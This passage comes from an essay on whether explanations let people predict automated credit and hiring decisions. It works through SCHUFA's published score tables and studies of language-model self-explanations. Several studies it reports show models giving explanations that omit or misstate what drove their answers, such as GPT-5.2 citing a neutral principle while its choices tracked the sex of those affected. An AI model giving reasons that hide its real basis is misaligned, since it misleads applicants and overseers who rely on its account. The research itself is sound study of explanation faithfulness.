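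The choice of cases also affects the scores. Celar and Byrne used only drivers with a blood alcohol level between 0.06 and 0.09 percent, close to the limit of 0.08. People would surely have scored above 66 percent if the cases had included drivers who were plainly sober or plainly drunk. Hase and Bansal's software produced altered film reviews that no critic would write, such as one that called a film "vibrant with devoid events". Applicants care about the few changes they might make, and their accuracy on those may differ from their average accuracy on cases a researcher picked.

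Finally, the model stayed the same throughout each experiment, and participants made their predictions soon after seeing the explanations. Celar and Byrne's participants took about 15 minutes to study the explanations and make all their predictions. An applicant who spends a year building a credit record has to remember the explanation for much longer, and by then the lender may have replaced the model it described.

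## What lenders and credit bureaus tell people in practice

Borrowers have their own money at stake, and some lenders and credit bureaus tell them more than the law requires. In the United States, a student lender let customers see their credit scores, though not the formula behind them. Since March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA has published the points that make up its new score. SCHUFA's disclosure is probably the closest thing to a natural test of whether people can predict a real system once they know its rule.

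### A score without its formula

Many US lenders use credit scores from the company FICO. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021), Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman report a field experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Borrowers who received messages saying they could look up their FICO score made fewer late payments than the others, and their scores rose slightly. In a survey of some of the borrowers, those who received the messages were also less likely to overestimate their score.

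The experiment shows that a score alone can correct people's beliefs about their credit and even change their behavior, but not that they could predict the result if their circumstances changed. A borrower who learns that their score is 640 still doesn't know how much it would rise if they paid off a credit card. People also don't need to know how the score works to pay on time, since most people already assume that late payments hurt it. The messages may have worked partly as reminders.

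### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA used to calculate six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek. People who asked for their own score received a seventh, the base score, which didn't match the ones companies used. SCHUFA also offered an online simulator, but it used only some of the criteria, according to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg. Users could learn roughly how SCHUFA treated people in their situation, but facts the simulator left out could still change their real score.

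The new score, introduced on 17 March 2026, has twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The table follows the list in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), taken from SCHUFA's website two days after the launch.

| Criterion | Points | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100 to 264 | People with none on record |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | People with a contract at least 20 years old |
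| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | People with an old card |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | People who have lived there for at least 20 years |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0 to 36 | People with none, or none newer than two years |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | People who stay with their bank |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | People with one at most |
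| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | People with none |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0 to 61 | People with no loan, or three years left at most |
| Record on instalment loans | 0 to 19 | People who have repaid one properly |
| Property loan | 0 to 55 | People with a current loan or a guarantee |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | People whose identity a bank or similar firm has checked |

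The minimum points add up to 100 and the maximum to 999, the two ends of the scale. SCHUFA says people can calculate their score from their own data without statistical expertise. They can view both the data and the score in a free online account.

Suppose someone who has never had an instalment loan is choosing between a three-year and a seven-year loan to buy furniture. Two of the criteria account for the difference between the two loans.

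| Criterion | No loan | Three-year loan | Seven-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest remaining term | 61 | 61 | 0 |
| Record on instalment loans | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The borrower also loses some of the 66 points for not having borrowed in the past year, but this loss is the same with either loan. The seven-year loan therefore lowers the score by 61 points more than the three-year loan. The borrower regains those 61 points after four years, when three years remain on the loan. Once they have repaid it properly, they have 19 points for their record, 10 more than if they had never borrowed.

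None of the explanations that the laws require would let a borrower predict how their score would change if their file were different. A careful reader with SCHUFA's full list of points and their own file could predict the score in every altered case. If the score were the decision, that would be an NSG of 1.

People can also use the points to decide when to apply. A person who has just settled a payment problem gets 100 points for the most important criterion, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. The problem stops counting after three years at the latest, so the points should then jump to 264. Someone who settled a bill two and a half years ago can see that waiting another six months may gain them 112 points, far more than anything else they could do in that time.

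SCHUFA calculates no score for a person who has an open payment problem, such as an unpaid debt. A company that asks about that person learns only that the problem exists. The person has to settle it before the points for anything else matter.

Scores on other criteria mostly improve with time. The age of the oldest bank contract, the age of the oldest credit card and the time at the current address together account for up to 244 points, nearly a quarter of the scale, and nobody can speed these up. The three criteria that count events over the past 12 months are worth up to 282 points, which people can recover within a year if they add no new events. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA updates its data and scores at the start of each calendar quarter, so a change may take up to three months to appear.

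### Results that common sense gets wrong

SCHUFA gives these points for the oldest bank contract, a category that includes current accounts with an overdraft, credit cards, leases and loans.

| Oldest bank contract | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Less than three months old | 0 |
| Three months | 3 |
| One year | 12 |
| Four years | 23 |
| Ten years | 49 |
| Twenty years or more | 69 |

The points rise with the account's age, as most people would expect. But someone with no bank contract gets 18 points, loses them all on opening a first account with an overdraft, and has regained only 12 after a full year. SCHUFA reasons that a person without an account can't overdraw one, while banks don't yet know how a new customer will behave.

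A reader who knew only that older contracts are better would almost certainly get this case wrong. It is a real example of the reversals that Barocas and colleagues warned about, and an exact table is much more useful here than a list of reasons.

Whether a first account raises or lowers the total depends on three criteria, so a person who looked up only the most obvious one could also easily get the direction wrong. A bank normally checks a new customer's identity, which adds 38 points if it was previously unchecked and more than makes up for the 18 lost. But the bank's inquiry also counts towards the criterion for new accounts, where three inquiries or new contracts in a year take away all 117 points.

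Many people may be unable to do the calculation, even though it is only addition. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that even a formula with eight inputs didn't help people, and SCHUFA's score has twelve criteria, most of them with several steps. SCHUFA's customers do have some advantages over the people in that experiment, because they are working with their own file, can take as long as they like, and have a tool in their online account that explains the points. Asking customers to predict how a house move or a new loan would change their score could show how well they predict in practice.

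### What people complained about

The closest substitute for such a test is vzbv's analysis of complaints that German consumer advice centres received from March to May 2026. It shows what went wrong for people who had access to a published rule, but not how common any problem was.

Some people couldn't explain why their rating had changed. The day after the launch, a person in Saxony wrote that consumers couldn't see which factors had caused the change or how to improve the score. Another asked SCHUFA specific questions and received only a general explanation. The published points couldn't have shown what caused the change, because they explain only the new score. Explaining a fall from "excellent" to "acceptable" would also require the old formula, which SCHUFA had kept secret.

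According to SCHUFA figures reported by Huertas, 83 percent of people stay in the same rating class under the new system, while 9 percent rise and 8 percent fall, mostly from "excellent" to "good". SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so if the figures apply to all of them, more than five million moved down. Predicting "no change" for everyone would have been right about five times out of six, but wrong for the people who needed a warning that their rating would fall.

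Other people understood the rule and disliked it. One had more than 300,000 euros available, no debts and a score of 695. None of the twelve criteria measures savings or income. If this person had never borrowed, they lost 55 points for having no property loan and 10 for having no repayment record, so they must have lost at least 239 of the 304 missing points for other reasons, perhaps recent moves, new accounts or inquiries. They could identify the exact reasons from the point values and their file. They would then know how to raise the score, but they wanted to be persuaded that it was fair, and the breakdown wouldn't do that.

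Several people objected that they lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone provider. Suppose someone replaces their only bank account, which is 20 years old, with one that has lower fees. Under the bank contract table, if the closed account stops counting, they drop from 69 points to 0 and are still 46 points short four years later. They also lose points for the new contract. Keeping the old account open would avoid the larger loss. vzbv notes that data protection law may prevent SCHUFA from permanently taking ended contracts into account, and that SCHUFA says it is working on solutions.

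Some of these people told the advice centres that they felt forced to plan their contracts around the score. This is evidence that they could predict it, at least roughly, and acted on the prediction. Such planning also looks more like gaming than improvement, in Miller and colleagues' sense, because staying with an expensive bank doesn't make anyone better at paying bills and may leave them with slightly less money to pay them.

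Another complaint is that customers can't control how often shops and phone companies ask SCHUFA about them, which these companies may do when a customer wants to pay by invoice or in instalments. Four such inquiries within a year can lower a score by 99 points, slightly more than moving house after 20 years at one address. A shopper who doesn't know that an online order involves an inquiry will predict no change in their score, even if they know the scoring rule well.

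The other complaint came from someone whose file showed the wrong length of residence. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if they provided a registration certificate, which they would have had to pay for, and didn't tell them where the wrong entry came from. The person could look up how many points the correction could add, up to 94, and decide whether that justified the fee. Under the old score they would have had to guess. Knowing the effect of the error didn't make SCHUFA fix it any sooner.

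SCHUFA disputes that the score is unfair to the young. A 22-year-old complained that the system treats short contracts and recent moves, which are normal at that age, as risks. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent" and that the new score can improve quickly. SCHUFA also counts several bank inquiries within 28 days as one, so people don't lose extra points for comparing offers.

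### How long the published points stay valid

Section 37a, Germany's new rule on scoring, has barred credit scores from using address data since 20 November 2026, eight months after SCHUFA published its points. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, gender, names and account transactions as the other excluded data. A month earlier, Hartmann's *Schufa* (2026) still described a score with twelve factors.

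It is unclear whether the ban covers the time someone has spent at their current address. SCHUFA could argue that a length of time reveals nothing about where a person lives. A claimant could reply that SCHUFA can only calculate it from address records. The question matters because only payment problems, inquiries from outside banking, and new bank accounts or cards are worth more points than this criterion.

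If SCHUFA has to remove the criterion, the effects depend on what it does with the 94 points. Suppose one person has 750 points and another has 656, and the only difference between them is that the first has lived at the same address for 20 years and the second has just moved. If SCHUFA deletes the criterion, both will have 656. A company that requires at least 700 points would then refuse the first person, whose circumstances haven't changed, unless it also lowered its threshold. If SCHUFA instead spreads the 94 points over the other criteria, every calculation based on the March table becomes slightly wrong, including the 61 points for the shorter loan.

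This case shows the difference between same-system and later-system prediction. A person who put off moving house in the spring of 2026 to protect their score would have predicted the system correctly at the time, but a change in the law could have removed the benefit within months. Publication still helps them afterwards, because they can compare the old and new tables to see what changed. Nobody could do that when SCHUFA replaced its secret scores in March.

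### The score and the bank's decision

Even if a borrower calculates their SCHUFA score exactly, the bank may use a different one. SCHUFA says that people and companies now see the same score, but when that score launched, only about a quarter of the companies that used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to it, according to Huertas. SCHUFA expected half to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks need their supervisor's approval before switching. Jäger quotes Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, who criticises the uncertainty about which score a company uses in the meantime.

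Some scores will also stay outside the published system. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA has sold banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025 (summarised in Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Banks request this score only about 300 times a week, while SCHUFA receives roughly 340,000 inquiries from companies every day, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out. Some large customers can also buy information from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has and how much they owe.

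SCHUFA denies breaking a promise. It says it never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the banking trade press, agrees that banks need more than one model, since judging a 500,000-euro mortgage like a 5,000-euro consumer loan would cause a bank serious problems. But it objects that customers see the transparent score while the bank may be using something else. The mortgage score has its own criteria and weights, and other special models are due to follow.

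Making the score easy to predict may make lenders' decisions harder to predict. Huertas warns that cutting the criteria from about 250 to twelve could make the score less precise, and advises lenders to check whether they also need other data or their own models. SCHUFA says that the new score remains highly accurate and that its customers' tests confirmed this. But if lenders do find it too imprecise, they will rely more on information that borrowers can't see.

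Besides using SCHUFA's data, banks apply their own criteria and check a customer's income and spending, as Jäger notes. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* reports that regional banks consider additional factors. The SCHUFA score doesn't include income, which decides most of the toy lender's cases. One open question vzbv lists for legislators is how people can find out what a score means for their chances of getting a loan or a phone contract.

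Choosing the loan that is better for the score can weaken a later mortgage application. The borrower who chose the three-year loan has a score 61 points higher than they would have had with the seven-year loan. But if they borrowed 10,000 euros, they now repay about 278 euros a month before interest, compared with 119 euros over seven years. A bank that checks their spending when they apply for a mortgage will see 159 euros less to spare each month, and the borrower can't tell from SCHUFA's table whether the bank will give more weight to that or to the 61 points.

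## Experiments on explanations given by language models

Anyone who knows SCHUFA's published points can calculate a score, because the points are the rule that produces it. A language model that screens job applications or assesses borrowers has no such table of points. If someone asks it why it refused an applicant, it generates new text in the same way it generates any other text. The model's own account of why it gave an answer, called a *self-explanation*, may reflect what drove the answer, or it may only be the kind of reason people usually give for such an answer.

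*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls a self-explanation incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that didn't. In one example, a model compares two candidates for a nursing job and favours a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man by 74 percent to 26. If age or sex influenced this, an explanation that mentioned only the woman's problem-solving skills would be incomplete, and the man might take a course in problem solving and still be rejected.

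Language models and lenders that use scorecards can both leave reasons out of their explanations, but a lender can look up the missing reasons in its scorecard. Nobody can yet read a language model's reasons from its weights in the same way, so researchers rely on testing whether its explanations help people predict its decisions.

### How much self-explanations help on average

Chen and colleagues (2023), whose bacon sandwich question appeared in the first section, ran the first test of this kind. People used one language model's explanations to predict how it would answer follow-up questions written by another model. Their predictions were often wrong, but they made none without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped.

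The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues includes such a round and is much larger. It covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read short profiles, answered yes-or-no questions about them, and explained each answer. The questions included whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether an employee would soon quit, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar cases from each of seven datasets. Five predictor models then used a model's answer to one case in a pair to predict its answer to the other.

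Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG (the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produced) ranged from 0.110 to 0.365. The table includes the models with the lowest and highest NSG and three of the strongest models.

| Model that explained its answers | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
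|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.110 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.365 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.284 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.284 |

Explanations from the better models prevented about a third of the errors that readers would otherwise have made. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Giving a model more time to reason hardly helped either.

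Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 0.78. The explanations reached 0.36, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Average NSG was 0.43 for questions about diabetes but only 0.06 for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from some models made predictions worse, with an NSG of −0.30 for Gemma 3 12B. None of the seven datasets involved credit or hiring decisions, so it is hard to say where such decisions would fall in this range.

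### Explanations that mislead every reader

Even when explanations help on average, some can do harm. Mayne and colleagues counted an explanation as highly misleading if all five predictors got the altered case wrong after reading it. Among the ten models they list, Gemini 3 Flash gave highly misleading explanations in 5.8 percent of cases, GPT-5.2 in 7.7 percent and Qwen 3 0.6B in 15.1 percent.

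One of these cases involved a self-driving car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the four women. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

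In both versions, GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died, which fits a preference for sparing women much better than it fits the stated principle. A rejected job applicant could receive an equally neutral reason, such as a policy of preferring local experience, and have no way to discover that they were rejected because of their sex.

In the income task, an explanation was about 1.4 to 1.6 times as likely to mislead every predictor if the altered case changed the person's education, while changes to race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mostly because models describe poorly how they use facts relevant to the task, not because they conceal social bias. This is an average across many cases, and there were exceptions. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status in its explanation, but its income prediction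 changed when those facts did.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A model's explanation of its own answer might help readers simply because it is a sensible account of the question, which any capable model could have written. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has information about how it reaches its answers that other models lack, its own explanations should be more useful than the replacements.

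Models' own explanations were only slightly more helpful than those from other model families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, with an NSG of 0.359 for their own explanations and 0.317 for those from other families. It was smallest for Gemma 3 models, at 0.350 and 0.332. For every family, explanations from other families provided at least 88 percent of the benefit of the models' own.

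The difference can still determine whether predictors are right in individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers increased the employee's time at the company and level of education, the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer after reading that model's explanation, but not after reading the other model's.

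*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage when it tested whether models could predict the effect of editing a prompt. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Each model trained on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other model. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. These were yes-or-no predictions by small models trained for the task, so the result doesn't contradict the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for free-form explanations. But neither experiment suggests that a model's explanation of itself tells readers much that a well-informed outsider couldn't.

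Training can improve a model's forecasts about itself even if the model has no special access to its own workings. In the same study, models trained on the results of thousands of edits became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including on prompts from a different source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that made its predictions from reading the same conversations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses the predictive test in training, scoring an explanation by how well it helps an outside reader predict the model's behaviour.

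### Asking a model what would change its answer

A refused applicant would probably ask what would have to be different for the model to approve them. A model that answers this question is giving a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations from seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

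The researchers used three tasks with only two to four facts per case. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask a model about every one and learn its whole decision boundary. They then asked the model to edit each case so that it would have given the opposite answer, and looked up the answer it had already given for the edited case. They call an edit valid if that answer differs from the answer for the original case.

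Models could nearly always produce a valid edit when its size didn't matter. On the income task, 97 percent of edits were valid on average. But when the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36 percent were valid. Most of the invalid edits were too small to reach the boundary.

The valid edits in the first condition were often much larger than necessary. Every edit by o3 was valid on all three tasks, but on average it overshot the smallest sufficient change by 16 percent of the full range of cases for income, 42 percent for house prices and 50 percent for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) 46 percent of the time.

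Suppose a language model had refused the toy applicant, who has an income of 38,000 euros and would need 58,000 for approval if nothing else changed. The two kinds of answer might look like this.

| Question to the model | Possible answer | Points | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have led to approval? | An income of 120,000, no missed payments and 25 years of credit history | 170 | Yes, but 60 points were enough |
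| What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | An income of 45,000 | 47 | No |

An applicant who receives the first answer may give up, even though a much smaller change would be enough. One who receives the second may spend a year getting a raise and then be refused again. If a lender's model performed as badly as the models did on the income task, about 64 percent of its answers to the second question would be wrong.

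Mayne, Kearns and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed edits. The reasoning models they tested could measure the size of a change almost perfectly, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem. Inconsistency wasn't either, since 91 percent of one model's failed edits on an income task failed under every wording when the researchers reworded the task in 50 ways. When they read 30 samples of another model's reasoning, they found that it never tried to predict its own answer to the edited case. It reasoned as if some other system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer raised the share of valid edits only from 21 to 23 percent.

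*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters. The models edited film reviews to reverse their own judgment of whether the review was positive, and edited pairs of sentences to change their judgment of the logical relation between them. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

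Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but they compared models that were all fairly capable. Reversing the judgment of a film review is also easier than finding a numerical threshold, because replacing "terrible" with "great" may be enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit preserved, not how far it was from the smallest edit that would have worked. Their results therefore don't show that larger models can find a boundary precisely.

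They also found that prompts can make explanations look better without making them more accurate. When a model first had to name the key evidence for its answer, its edits were smaller and matched human reasoning more closely, but they changed its answer less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations by how reasonable they seemed would have preferred the less accurate ones.

### People as readers

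In most of these experiments, language models read the explanations and predicted the answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* also tested 28 people. They saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no general knowledge question and predicted its answer to a related question, both before and after reading an explanation.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
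| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by 14 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be due to chance and gives an NSG of only 0.05. Confidence rose much more. Experiments with people on simpler scoring models found a similar gap between how well readers thought they understood a system and how well they could predict it.

The participants' notes help explain the result. They predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, for example that only some students qualify for free school lunches, but badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant read that a mail carrier's job was less dangerous than certain others, concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers to be in danger, and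 changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations than people did, about 15 points for a strong reader and 31 for a weak one, averaged over three explaining models and several kinds of question. On the questions that people also answered, a model reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with model readers may therefore be a poor estimate of what applicants would gain. Those gains also varied by model, with the two strongest predictors gaining about 5 points from explanations and the other three 11 or 12.

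The form of the explanation also matters. Hong and Roth tested three small models that answered questions about a passage of text. They compared the models' self-explanations with feature attributions, which identified the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the answer. GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

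| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution that a language model had rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

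Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The order of the table doesn't hold for every task. For the Qwen 3 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, short explanations helped readers more than the raw reasoning, which was over five times as long.

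The comparison between the quoted sentence and the fluent prose is the most relevant to a refused applicant. Both came from the same attribution method, but the fluent prose lost most of the benefit. Many proposals for automated refusal letters include this kind of rewriting.

### Models that explain hiring and credit decisions

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models as résumé screeners, with 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. It found that the models' decisions often diverged from the justifications they gave. When a model compared two résumés, its choice also depended on which one came first. An applicant who lost because of the order would learn nothing useful from a justification that cited qualifications.

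A rejected applicant may also be told that their application lacked something. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) examined this kind of explanation. Its "candidates" were possible answers to quiz questions, such as films with short descriptions. The models had to choose one, name another they had ruled out, and state what its description lacked. In about 32 percent of specific rejections, the description contained the supposedly missing fact.

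In the other cases, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. With one group of three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The difference wasn't statistically reliable with another group, or when there were six options instead of four. Supplying a fact listed as missing in a model's response may therefore help, but an applicant couldn't count on it.

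In lending, the language model often explains a decision made by another system. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a growing line of work in which a scoring model makes the decision, a method such as SHAP or LIME calculates how much each fact counted, and a language model turns the numbers into prose. A borrower would have as much trouble checking this text as checking a language model's explanation of its own decision.

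*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a refused loan. According to the letter, the applicant's risk was 70 percent and the lender required 25 percent or less. The main reason was the loan's 48-month length, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The letter advised the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months".

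The letter perfectly matched the SHAP values it described. It also gave the score and the pass mark, which a US lender may leave out. But the applicant can't tell whether an 18-month loan would reduce the risk from 70 percent to 25 percent. The 18-month figure is an average among other borrowers, so it has the same weakness as the comparison groups in US notices.

### True reasons that leave people refused

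*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often such advice works. The study used seven sets of fixed rules, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Software applied the rules, and 20 language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained the refusals. Because the rules were exact, the study could calculate what the decision would have been if the applicant's facts had been different.

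In one case, a family applying for public housing had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact alone was enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family had reduced its assets and applied again, it would still have been refused because of the home.

Arunkumar V tested whether each explanation named enough facts for an applicant to get approved by changing them. When an applicant had failed for several reasons, small open models named enough facts in 23 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the five strongest models did so in 92 to 99 percent. Independent reasons made the task harder, and the five strongest models averaged 84 percent when there were four or more.

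That is a generous standard, because the applicant may still have to work out which change to make and how large to make it. In a stricter test, the study made exactly the changes an explanation proposed and ran the rules again. When 13 of the models addressed their explanations to the applicant, the advice worked as written in 8 to 56 percent of cases. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weren't among those 13, so the best current models might do better.

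Checking whether the reasons were true barely helped identify which explanations would work. GPT-6 Luna, acting as a judge, rated 84 percent of the explanations as correct or nearly correct. When the study instead asked it whether acting on an explanation would bring approval, it rated a workable explanation above an unworkable one 97 percent of the time.

Nearly all the open models gave better explanations when instructed to name every rule that caused the refusal. An instruction to tell the person what to change didn't help the three models that received it. Access to the rules also made a large difference. Gemma-4-31B named enough facts in 97 percent of cases when it had the rules, but in only 58 percent when it had just the application and the decision. For public housing, the share fell from 100 to 15 percent. A bank could have similar problems if it uses a language model to write its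 letters without giving it information about how the scoring model works.

### Why explanations help less near the decision boundary

The average gains that Mayne and colleagues report and models' poor performance when asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer can both hold, because the two tests measure different things. A reader can predict many altered cases correctly by recognising that most changes won't affect the answer, but a refused applicant wants to know which changes will affect it.

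Suppose a lender's model would still refuse the applicant in 80 of 100 altered cases and approve them in the other 20. The table shows how an explanation could affect a reader's predictions.

| | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases that stay refusals | 52 | 66 |
| 20 cases that become approvals | 12 | 10 |
| All 100 cases | 64 | 76 |

The explanation has an NSG of 0.33, about as good as explanations from the better models in the study. But after reading it, the reader recognises fewer of the changes that would lead to approval.

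The numbers in this table are invented, but the published results show a similar pattern. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the answer to change when it didn't. Explanations roughly halved this error for three of the five predictors. All five improved more on cases where the answer stayed the same than on cases overall.

| Predictor | Gain where the answer stayed the same | Gain over all cases |
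|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.4 points | 11.9 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.2 points | 10.9 points |
| gemma-3-27B-it | 15.4 points | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.8 points | 5.2 points |
| gemini-3-flash | 5.4 points | 4.8 points |

The overall gain is an average, so the gain must have been smaller in cases where the answer changed. For gpt-oss-20b, the gain in those cases would have been negative if the answer stayed the same more than about 63 percent of the time.

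For all eight GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models in the study, explanations helped readers more when the model rated its confidence in its answer as high rather than medium. The pattern was less consistent among the smaller open models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points at high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low, a rating it rarely chose. Models are probably less confident about borderline cases. If so, their explanations help least with the applicants closest to approval.

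Companies have since released models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, that are more capable than those Mayne and colleagues tested. Arunkumar V's results suggest that such models are much better at naming all the relevant facts when they are given someone else's written rules. When a model decides by its own judgment, it has no written rules to consult, and finding its decision boundary still requires running it on altered cases.

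## What a duty to explain could require of frontier AI

Suppose a bank replaces its scoring formula with a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The bank rents the model from its maker and sends it each loan application over the internet. If the model rejects an application, the laws described so far require the bank to explain the decision, but the bank may not have the evidence it needs to do so.

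### What the makers of models must provide

Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that a firm's records often show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. The maker may also update or replace the model. If a bank refuses someone a loan in May and they ask why in October, the bank may be unable to reproduce the refusal, let alone find out what the model would have decided if the applicant's income had been higher. The bank could send the applicant reasons generated by the current model, but if the model has changed since May, those reasons would be a guess about a different model's decision.

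The EU's AI Act requires a firm that sells a finished high-risk system, such as credit-scoring software, to give its customers instructions. These include, "where applicable", information "relevant to explain its output", according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* shows. But a bank that builds its own scoring system on a rented model is probably the provider of that system, so it would have no supplier to ask for these instructions.

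The bank would have to rely on Article 53, which has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, subject to protection for trade secrets (activeMind.legal reproduces the wording). The documentation must at least include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*. None of that would help the bank work out why the model refused a particular borrower. The bank could argue that it needs to know more to comply with Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, but the Act doesn't specify what else the maker would have to provide.

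Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that makers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which would include most frontier models.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, regulate the developers of frontier models directly. They focus on catastrophic risks and require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives someone who is refused a loan a right to an explanation from the model's developer.

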